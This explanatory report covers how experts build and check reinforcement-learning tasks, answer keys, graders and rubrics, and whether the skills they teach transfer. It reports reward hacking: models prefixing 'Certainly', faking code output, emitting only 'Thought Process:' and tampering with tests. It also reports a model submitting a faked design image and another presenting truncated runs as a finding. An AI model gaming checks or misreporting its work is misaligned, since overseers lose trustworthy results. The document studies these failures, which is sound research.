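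The 68-point difference is also a product of the design, because Tian and colleagues built the tasks to be unsolvable without the document. They compare their result with benchmarks that weren't built this way. On customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, adding a procedure manual raised GPT-4.1's score from 34.2% to 51.8%. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, background notes from scientists raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 26.0% to 35.4%. Both models are old, and newer ones may need such notes less.

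The customs benchmark HSCodeComp showed that written rules don't always help, because the hard part can be deciding which rule takes precedence. That kind of expertise is difficult to convey in a document, so a task that requires it tests more than the ability to follow instructions.

### When an obscure fact spoils a task

Tasks built on private rules would not give Opus much to learn from, with or without the document that states the rules. Without it, the tasks are impossible. Tian and colleagues conjecture that such tasks will stay difficult even as models get better at correcting their own mistakes, because no amount of checking would reveal that the overhead rate is 12%. This is probably true, but only when the model doesn't have the document. With the document, Opus already passed eight of the 15 tasks every time.

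The parts costing task met the retention rule, but Opus passed every attempt with the document and failed every attempt without it, while Qwen failed every attempt. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so it would have had no training signal in any of these three cases. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their rule permits this. Mixed results occurred in 43% of the model-and-task pairs they kept, compared with 40% before selection. They trained no model on the tasks, so the study provides no evidence that such tasks make good training material.

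Reinforcement learning is also an inefficient way to teach a fact. The model learns nothing unless it sometimes guesses the correct overhead rate, 12%, in which case training makes that guess more common. It then memorises one company's accounting rule, which a single sentence could have supplied, and may apply the same rate to companies that use a different one.

Published benchmarks raise a similar question. Humanity's Last Exam has a well-known sample question about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another gives a tombstone inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic script, and asks for a translation. Few people could answer either. But practice at translating inscriptions should help with other inscriptions, whereas knowing the number of tendons helps with little else. (A good anatomist might work out the answer from related birds, in which case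 the hummingbird question tests more than memory.)

Rarity alone is therefore a poor reason to put a fact into a task. It is better to include a fact that practitioners use often, or one that a model can discover with a reusable method. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees made the related point that tasks should resemble each other enough to draw on common skills.

A task that depends on a rule the model can neither know nor find is unfair as well as uninformative, because a competent attempt can still score zero. The task's designer can fix this by putting the rule in the environment, where a person doing the job would find it. In the customs example, the importer's product list could go in the same folder as the invoice, and the agent would have to notice the abbreviations and look them up. Deciding which papers a broker would have on the desk also takes expertise.

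Builders can also vary the rule. Tian and colleagues suggest generating new versions of a task with different values, so that a model can't do well by memorising old answers. If the overhead rate is 12% in one version and 15% in the next, and the answer key changes with it, the model has to read the document every time.

One could still object that the model is only using a key that somebody gave it. Tian and colleagues accept that this "overlaps with but is not identical to professional competence". The overlap is large, though, because a new accountant also gets a manual and has to apply it accurately to messy records. The tasks leave out cases that the manual doesn't cover and cases where following it would produce an absurd result, which is when an employer most needs an experienced person.

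### Proving that a question is answerable

The science benchmark GPQA used people to rule out questions that were easy or relied on private facts. Its 61 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork, had doctorates or were working towards them, and earned about $95 an hour on average. After one expert wrote a question, a second tried to answer it and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third tried the revised version. Skilled people from other fields then attempted it with full access to the web. Question writers earned bonuses when the experts got their questions right and the outsiders got them wrong.

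*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA as one of its test sets, reports the results. People from outside a question's field spent more than 30 minutes on a typical question and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Experts in the field got 65%, or 74% after leaving out questions on which they later recognised a clear mistake. The best-known version, GPQA Diamond, keeps the 198 of 448 questions that both experts who checked them answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

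The two groups of checkers catch different defects. The other experts catch questions that depend on a private fact, such as one company's overhead rate, because they can't answer them either. The outsiders catch questions whose answers anyone can look up. A question that the experts can answer and the outsiders can't probably depends on knowledge that specialists share and that half an hour of searching doesn't provide.

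Writing the wrong options also takes expertise. An outsider can dismiss a silly option without knowing any chemistry, so the author has to predict what someone with partial knowledge would believe. The same skill is useful when a task has no options. A broker might include the plastic filament in a shipment because its obvious code is wrong. With a product whose obvious code was right, an agent could pass without reading the chapter notes.

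The experts' work did not keep GPQA Diamond difficult for long. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and later models more than doubled that score. The experts' checks showed that the questions were sound, but not whether they would be hard for the next model.

Humanity's Last Exam recruited more widely. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI invited submissions from anyone with suitable expertise, and nearly 1,000 people contributed. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and successful contributors could become co-authors of the paper. The organisers first tested each submission on several leading models and rejected questions the models could answer. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 passed this stage and went to reviewers with graduate degrees. The public benchmark has 2,500 questions.

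| | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Paid contractors with or near a doctorate | Volunteers competing for prizes | Practitioners with 14 years' experience on average |
| Check on the task | Two other experts tried to answer | Experts reviewed the question and its answer | Several rounds of expert review |
| Check on difficulty | Skilled outsiders with web access | Leading models of the time | None comparable; tasks take hours of skilled work |
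| Scoring | Four options | Options or a short exact answer | Experts compare the result with a person's work |

Models can check difficulty faster and more cheaply than skilled outsiders, but their failures are harder to interpret. A model may miss a question because it requires deep understanding, because it concerns an obscure detail, or because the answer key is wrong. Reviewers who see the proposed answer may also be more likely to accept it than people who have to find it themselves. GPQA's procedure is better in this respect, and it follows the same principle as the blind solve that practitioners want for tasks with a 0% pass rate.

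### Deciding what counts as good

OpenAI recruited practitioners with at least four years' experience to write the tasks in GDPval. The tasks take an experienced person about seven hours on average. There is no answer key, so other experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's and choose one or call it a tie. Kourabi and Patel report that GPT-5.2, then the leading model, won or tied about 71% of the time.

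This method allows for qualities that nobody listed in advance. Tests are plentiful in programming, but one researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass them and some make better engineering trade-offs than others. But a comparison doesn't measure how bad the losing work is. In the customs example, an agent might win on 11 shipments with slightly clearer paperwork and lose on the twelfth because it under-declared the duty, which a broker would care about far more.

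A model can only partly imitate the experts' choices. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* cites OpenAI's finding that an automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. It also reports that GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a 3D design. A judge could detect the fake only by opening the project file and inspecting the shapes, which someone who had used the software would know to do.

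Epoch AI has tried a more direct test by having models do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, published in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, one attempt per task and no human help. Each also had about as much background information as a new employee would get. This largely answers the objection about hidden rules, since a model that fails had much the same information as a person in its position.

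In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored models' work by the share of rubric items it satisfied, using the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing staff, because the satisfied items may be the easy ones. A manager would have rejected the work or sent it back in every case.

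Specialist judgement helps a grader recognise mistakes in a task. In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs never produced an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The numbers in the report could all have been correct, so to see the mistake, a grader has to know what a cut-off run looks like and that a careful researcher would check for it. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, whereas an Epoch designer made a simple one.

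A second round followed in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, the two models are roughly tied at the top. Grading by people who do the job therefore revealed a large difference that the index did not.

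The size of that difference is less certain than its direction. In a test with 11 tasks and one attempt at each, as in October, a single complete failure lowers a model's average by about 9 points. Experts at another organisation might also weigh the same work differently. Expert grading doesn't always separate the top two models, which tied in October.

Hong's results also show that the task builder has to choose the standard. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as Epoch expects of its employees. A builder who had asked for contractor-level work would have passed those attempts. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let them set the standard alone.

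Experts can also use their standards to tell when a task is no longer useful. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Knowing the models as well as the field

Barber and Denain's interviewees think task writers need more than domain knowledge. One founder ranked "domain knowledge and expert level prompting" above machine learning skill for people who write tasks. A researcher added product sense, a feel for how people use AI tools. Another thought a very heavy user of the coding agent Claude Code might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of what models can do.

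A domain expert knows what is difficult for people, but different things are difficult for models. A broker might find a 300-line invoice demanding because it takes concentration, while an agent with a spreadsheet tool may process it easily but misread one vague product description. Hume was an expert in the work covered by the Anthropic hiring test, but still had to try each new version on Claude to learn whether it was hard enough.

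Knowledge of the domain and knowledge of where the model fails can come from different people. A broker can propose products and explain the correct codes, while a colleague runs a model on each one, reads the attempts and reports where it goes wrong. The broker can then judge whether a failure comes from a gap in the model's understanding, a missing document or a badly worded instruction. Without the broker, the colleague might keep a task only because the model fails it.

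A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher worried about contractors who use a language model to do the writing. For example, a broker who asks a model for twelve tricky products will probably get distinctions that the model can already make, and the developer will have paid for expertise that isn't in the task.

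## How do wrong answer keys and weak graders damage what a model learns?

Even a realistic task of the right difficulty teaches the wrong thing if the grader scores attempts incorrectly. A false pass is a wrong attempt that the grader accepts, and a false fail is a correct attempt that it rejects. The harm depends on how often the model actually succeeds at the task and on whether the grader's errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

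### Grader errors at low and high pass rates

Suppose a grader accepts 2% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of right ones, and the model's true pass rate on a hard task is 2%. Out of 10,000 attempts, 200 are right, and the grader accepts 180 of them. It also accepts 196 of the 9,800 wrong attempts, so only 48% of the rewarded attempts are right. If the true pass rate were 50%, the same grader would accept 4,500 right attempts and 100 wrong ones, and 98% of the rewarded attempts would be right.

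| True pass rate | Share of accepted attempts that are right | Share of rejected attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 83% | 1% |
| 50% | 98% | 9% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 48% |
| 98% | over 99.9% | 83% |

At high pass rates, the rejected attempts cause the trouble because GRPO gives large advantages to rare outcomes. If the grader accepts 15 attempts out of 16, each accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +0.26 and the rejected one gets about −3.9. If the rejection is a false fail, the update trains the model strongly against a correct answer.

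A task that the model always solves should produce no update. But this grader would reject at least one right attempt in 81% of groups of 16, and the score differences in those groups would come entirely from grading errors. Software that discards groups with identical scores would keep these groups. On an impossible task, the grader would pass at least one wrong attempt in 28% of groups. The task's measured pass rate would be 2%, enough to meet the minimum that some of Barber and Denain's interviewees use.

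In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe training a small reasoning model for the company Zyphra, also in groups of 16. Even a coarse grader was useful while the model was weak. Near saturation, they write, small grader errors and incomplete code tests "can dominate the remaining gradient signal", often causing learning to level off. They could usually trace a plateau to tasks that were too easy, tasks that were impossible within the length limit, or a flaw in the grader or data that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. This is one project's observation, not a controlled test, but it fits the arithmetic. Between training stages they removed the easiest tasks, which are also the ones where false fails matter most.

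Most of ZAYA1's reinforcement learning divided each score's difference from the group mean by that mean, instead of by the standard deviation. In a group of 16 attempts, a lone rejection then gets only −1, but a lone acceptance gets +15, compared with +3.9 under standard GRPO. This reduces the harm from false fails on easy tasks but makes false passes on hard tasks more dangerous.

If the errors are random, they do less harm than the table suggests. In the 2% example, a right attempt has a 90% chance of a reward and a wrong one has a 2% chance, so over many groups training still favours the right attempts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grader error, give the general rule. Before GRPO's division by the standard deviation, random errors multiply the average update by:

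J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate

Here J is 0.88, so the model still improves, but a little more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds, both in theory and in experiments with code, that training improves the model when J is positive and makes it worse when J is negative. The kind of error still matters somewhat. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the model in those experiments scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 with a clean grader.

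A wrong answer key doesn't fit this rule, because it produces the same error every time. If the customs broker's key has a wrong code, for example, the grader accepts only shipments with that same wrong code.

### Errors in well-known keys and tests

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its agents on Humanity's Last Exam and noticed mistakes in the answer key. It then used human reviewers and AI to compare the text-only chemistry and biology answers with published research. About 29% (±3.7 points) were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to fully check its accuracy.

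Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, put the rate of expert disagreement on a health-focused subset at 18%, or 25% under a counting rule closer to FutureHouse's. The true figure is uncertain, but if the key is wrong on 18% to 29% of such questions, a scientist who answered every question correctly would score only about 71% to 82%. A model that scored much higher would have to give some of the same wrong answers as the key. FutureHouse has since released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

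The organisers kept only questions that leading models got "wrong", which probably made this worse, because a model nearly always disagrees with a wrong key. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. The same thing happens when a developer looks for hard training tasks by keeping those a model fails.

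OpenAI found a similar concentration of faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that engineers chose from 1,699 candidates in 2024, with three independent reviews of each. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 tries. The audit did not cover the other 362. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

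In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention, so a working fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

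Such tests can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. On one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Training on a task like this would reinforce recall of one project's history.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best models had reached 80.3%, so at least 10 points of that score must have come from broken tasks, some of which have tests that accept incomplete fixes.

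In mathematics, the key may be right, but the program that compares answers with it may be too rigid and reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that four settings of widely used mathematics graders accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all equivalent to the reference. *TinyV* (2025) traces many wrongly rejected answers to ordinary words in the answer or the key. According to Gupta and Joshi, that project audited 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct. Having a small model recheck the rejected answers raised accuracy after training by 2.6 to 2.8 points.

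### Training on deliberately wrong scores

Several experiments have found that models can still learn well when many of their scores are wrong. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on 374 short Python problems, scoring each attempt by the share of unit tests it passed. They reversed the test results for a random share of the groups of attempts. With clean scores, the model averaged 89.0% on 90 other problems late in training. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered this average by less than a point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. The runs were small, and at 20% the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

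Arithmetic explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every score in a group exactly reverses its advantages. If this happens to 20% of groups, the other 80% still push the model in the right direction, so the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. Reversing the scores of single attempts distorts the comparison within a group, and it seemed to do more damage. The model's best score was 86.4% with 10% of attempts reversed, compared with 89.1% with 10% of groups reversed.

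Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment by Lv and colleagues with an even higher error rate. Training with reversed scores on 40% of the questions still raised a Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% after clean training. However, a Llama model of similar size collapsed when the scores were reversed on 30% of the questions.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier reports that a model learned nearly as much from a wholly incorrect answer key as from a correct one. They checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect answers and found that eight were right. They then removed the right answers they could find, about 16% of the set, and repeated the training. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with a correct key, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting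 its answer in a box. When 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, the average loss on five benchmarks was about 1.5 points.

They also tested errors that people had made in BIRD, a popular training set for turning English questions into database queries. One author corrected a random sample of 600 queries and another checked the corrections. They found errors in 372 of them, or 62%. Five models of 32 to 685 billion weights scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original queries than on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for wrong rewards did not reliably help.

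The studies disagree mostly because they tested different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, so mistakes tended to cancel out, whereas a wrong key repeats the same mistake every time. Zhu and Kang's wrong mathematics answers also came from the model they then trained, so the training rewarded mistakes it was already likely to make. An expert contractor who lets a language model write the key could produce the same effect. The small loss at 10% suggests that a few wrong keys are unlikely to ruin a training run, but better algorithms have not removed the need to correct them.

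Some of the evidence that models tolerate wrong scores may not show that they learned from the scores. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on a newer test, and other model families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematics.

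### Errors that a model learns to exploit

False passes are most dangerous when a model can learn to cause them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added specific faults to an otherwise perfect grader for sums with decimals. In three of the runs, according to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with the fault-free grader, 64.3% with one that accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing "python".

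| Fault in the grader | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower, mostly with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers near the right number | Levels off too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses |

When the trigger was "Certainly", the model mostly kept solving the problems and put the word in front. Soon nearly every attempt passed, so the model had nothing left to learn from. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote something that looked like code and then made up the output, and the rewards trained it to stop doing real arithmetic. Whether a fault did serious damage depended on how often the trigger appeared at the start and on whether attempts containing it were more or less accurate than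 average.

The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the final result. In one test, the grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right number. Accepting wrong answers on only one side halved that range and led to fewer false passes at the start, but the final result was worse. The model seems to have learned to overestimate or underestimate, depending on which side the grader accepted.

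These are examples of reward hacking, earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Real graders have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a run against a model judge in which 94% of the trained model's answers ended up being only the words "Thought Process:". In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, a judge with 4 billion weights gave steadily higher scores while the programs got worse, and the model trained with it never scored above 70.4%. The model trained with a 30-billion-weight judge reached 87.1%. Each result comes from a single run, but the weaker judge accepted more wrong programs.

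Someone who knows the work can often see a loophole that a programmer would miss. In the customs example, a programmer might award full marks when the first six digits of a code match, because those follow the international standard. A broker would know that the last four can change the duty. Training with the lenient grader would give an agent no incentive to get those four right.

Experts can't foresee every loophole, because different models find different ones. In another experiment in the review, some Qwen models learned to tamper with their tests, while a Llama model of similar size did not. But fixing known loopholes can work well. In one set of agent tasks, it cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of genuine success.

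### Rubrics and model judges

For a legal memo or a medical answer, the grader is often a language model that judges whether the answer meets each criterion in a rubric. An all-or-nothing rule accepts the answer only if it meets every criterion, while a proportional rule gives credit for the share of criteria met, sometimes with more weight on the important ones.

The effect of the judge's mistakes depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and the judge misses 5% of the criteria an answer meets and credits 10% of those it doesn't, with each error independent of the others. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a perfect answer passes only 60% of the time, and an answer that fails one criterion passes 6% of the time. Under the proportional rule, their average scores are 0.95 and 0.865.

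All-or-nothing scoring therefore produces many false fails but few false passes. As with partial credit for separate customs codes, a model can learn from proportional scoring sooner, but an answer can score well while missing the one point that matters, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The two rules can score the same model quite differently. In Plesner and colleagues' clean runs, programs from the best checkpoints passed about 90% of the individual tests, but only about 81% of the programs passed all three of their tests.

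A compromise is to make a few criteria compulsory and give partial credit for the rest in proportion to how many are met. Washbourne and colleagues did something similar when training ZAYA1 to follow instructions. They gave zero to any answer that broke an explicit instruction and had a second model score the remaining answers for quality. An expert is well placed to decide which criteria should be compulsory.

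Judges vary widely in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on met and unmet criteria, ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%. In a study by Mahmoud and colleagues, also covered in the review, a weak judge had 10.3% false passes and 6.8% false fails on medical criteria, and 19.8% and 4.4% on scientific ones. These figures measure agreement with a panel of stronger models, whereas OpenAI's comparison for GDPval measured agreement with human experts.

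Adding judges helps less than one might hope, because they make similar mistakes. In one test, nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two.

Even with a perfect judge, a bad rubric can reward the wrong things. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the model hadn't met rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, the share didn't rise. Yet when judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had apparently learned to satisfy the rubric at the expense of qualities the rubric left out. In a separate experiment, models trained on rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while models trained on rubrics written with one scored 35.9. Both results suggest that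 expertise matters more in writing the criteria than in applying them.

### Checking tasks and graders

An expert's answer key needs checking too. Experienced people reached 95% accuracy on HSCodeComp. At that rate, one broker working alone would assign the right tariff code to all twelve products in a shipment only 54% of the time, so nearly half of the answer keys for such tasks would contain an error.

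A blind solve by a second expert catches most of these errors. If two brokers code the products separately and settle their disagreements correctly, a wrong code survives only when both make the same mistake. Suppose they err independently, and half of their joint errors coincide. Then about 0.1% of the codes and 1.5% of the shipments would be wrong. The real figures would be higher, because brokers tend to find the same products difficult and may have learned the same bad habits.

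A blind solve tests the instruction and the key, but the second expert may never trigger a fault in the grader, so someone also has to review the grader itself. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers examined each flagged task. They studied the description, tests and reference solution and formed their own opinions before seeing the automated review's findings. They judged tests that accept incomplete work to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the automated review. AI reviewers are useful for finding suspicious tasks, but on this evidence they may overlook many false passes.

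Reading the model's attempts reveals errors that neither check would find. The most useful attempts to read are the accepted ones on tasks the model almost never passes and the rejected ones on tasks it nearly always passes. As the arithmetic at the start of this section shows, a reviewer will find far more errors among these than in a random sample.

Software can help with the reading. Washbourne and colleagues measured how much each stretch of an attempt could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses very well. If any stretch shrank to less than 5% of its original size, they gave the attempt a zero, even when its final answer was right.

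Developers can also use a more reliable grader for some training steps. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect grader at one step in every ten, models that would have levelled off too early kept improving. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it at every second step, which would be impractical if the grader were a human expert.

Checks of a grader made before training can go out of date because the model's attempts change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. They recommend measuring false passes and false fails on attempts by the model being trained, at the start and end of training.

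## Do skills learned from expert-built tasks carry over to other work?

A developer who pays for tasks about customs shipments usually hopes the model will also improve at other work. Improvement on tasks unlike those in training is called transfer. Several experiments with expert-written tasks have found transfer, but hardly any compare those tasks with cheaper ones.

### The CoreCraft experiment

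*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Surge, reports one of the most detailed experiments. The model works as a customer support agent for a simulated online retailer of computer parts. The simulation holds more than 2,500 linked records, such as orders, warranties, support tickets and company policies, which the agent reaches through 23 tools. Each attempt runs in its own copy of the company, so a return the agent processes early on shows up in its later searches. Domain experts wrote the tasks and a rubric for each one.

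Surge AI has published a few example tasks. In one, an employee asks whether a customer can still return a workstation. The policy allows returns for 21 days after delivery, and the simulated date is 1 December. The order record shows that the parcel has arrived, but not when. GPT-5.2 searched the shipping records and found a delivery date of 13 November, so the customer could still return it. Gemini 3 Flash apparently misread digits in the shipment's ID number as a delivery date of 5 November, and refused the return. In another task, the search tool returns at most ten orders without indicating that there are more, and the agent has to notice this and search again with earlier dates.

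The researchers split the tasks at random into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. They trained GLM 4.6, an openly available model with 357 billion weights, using a version of GRPO. The model went through the training tasks once, with 16 attempts at each. A language model judged the attempts, and the reward was the share of rubric criteria met. In testing, an attempt passed only if it met every criterion.

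| Test | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out CoreCraft tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% | 11.39 |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |
| BFCL Parallel (several function calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| BFCL Simple (single function calls) | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 |

The held-out tasks share a retailer, tools and policies with the training tasks, so a model could improve on them partly by memorising the 21-day return window or the search tool's limits. Neither would help on the other four tests. τ²-Bench Retail still involves work similar to the training tasks, but Toolathlon includes managing servers and grading coursework, so it is the best test of transfer here.

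Toolathlon is also the only test the researchers ran more than once. The trained model scored 25.0%, 26.9% and 25.0% in three runs. It passed 17.6% of the tasks in all three, up from 9.3% before training. It also averaged 33.2 steps per task, up from 27.9, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough exploration and checking.

The paper reports uncertainties of ±2.2 and ±0.6 points for the two Toolathlon averages and calls them standard deviations. But the three scores after training have a standard deviation of about 1.1, and 0.6 is their standard error. If 2.2 is also a standard error, the gain is about three times its uncertainty, so chance variation between test runs probably doesn't explain it. However, all three runs tested the same trained model, and repeating the training might have produced a different gain. The paper gives no error bar for the held-out tasks, but with 150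 of them, the standard error of the gain is about 5 points at most. The model therefore almost certainly improved on these tasks, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Did the experts make the difference?

CoreCraft training evidently helped with other work that involves tools. Mehta and colleagues credit the variety and difficulty of the tasks, the experts' rubrics and the realistic workflows. To test that, they would have to train the same model in the same way on, say, 1,000 tasks that a language model had written for the same simulated shop. They didn't do this, and they leave tests with synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics and a simpler company to future work. Until someone runs those tests, it remains possible that almost any practice with tools might have produced the improvement.

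The researchers also argue that the gains on Toolathlon were broadest in categories whose structure resembles CoreCraft's. Their breakdown by category gives scores only for the trained model, so readers can't check where it improved. All six authors work for Surge, one of the data companies that Barber and Denain say now sell training environments, which makes replication by another group more valuable.

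The closest thing to the missing comparison comes from medicine. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, for which physicians had written rubrics. They repeated the training on the same prompts with rubrics that a language model had written, and tested every version on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts. The scores of 32.0 and 35.9 in the previous section come from this experiment, which also included the physicians' rubrics:

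| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Overall mark from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Overall mark from 1 to 10, no reference answer | 23.9% |

Given a good answer to work from, the language model wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians'. The test used physicians' rubrics, which should if anything have favoured the model trained on them. The 1.1-point difference means little, because the paper gives no error bars for these scores and another of its tables lists 37.2% for what seem to be similar rubrics. The larger gap between 35.9% and 32.0% suggests that expertise still mattered, but that one good answer provided most of it.

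Even that gap may be closing. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without a reference answer, the trained model scored 34.2%, within a point of the result with the physicians' rubrics. GPT-4o is now old, and current models can probably identify more of what a physician would look for.

Medicine may be an unusually easy case because so much of its knowledge is in print. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, supports this idea. It reports that good prompting can produce rubrics close to professional ones where general models already know the conventions. Its developers needed real work products to capture the unwritten standards of a particular role, and they collected 1,723 of them from 57 financial occupations. They compared rubrics but did not train a model on them. Still, their result suggests that a physician's rubric for a common illness adds less than an accountant's rubric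 for one bank's internal reports.

Outside the professions, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim for experts. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights on about 900 requests, such as drawing up a schedule under many conditions, each with an expert-written rubric of typically 19 criteria. The model's score rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF, a test of following instructions, and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. Every training request was a single message, yet one of the largest gains, 22.1 points, was in following instructions from earlier in a conversation. The researchers suggest that tracking 19 requirements in one message takes the same skill as tracking requirements that build up over many messages.

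They argue that the experts' rubrics were responsible, noting that another group gained only 6.7 points on AdvancedIF with synthetic rubrics, though they concede that the two projects used different models and training methods. They also cite a finding that human-written rubrics are about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones. That figure measures only the rubrics' accuracy, and the medical experiment shows that a model trained on machine-written rubrics can still do as well as one trained on human-written ones.

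AdvancedIF is also less independent than Mehta, Panavas and colleagues suggest when they describe it as Meta's benchmark, with different rubric authors. Surge's own experts wrote its prompts and rubrics for Meta, as Mehta and Chen (2026) disclose in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. The MultiChallenge result is therefore better evidence of transfer, although it too comes from a single training run.

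A smaller experiment by another group supports the same conclusion. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that training on part of AdvancedIF raised the average score on 81 held-out prompts from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers used those same prompts to pick the best of ten saved versions, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. The held-out prompts were also the same kind as the training prompts, so the result shows learning but not transfer to other kinds of work.

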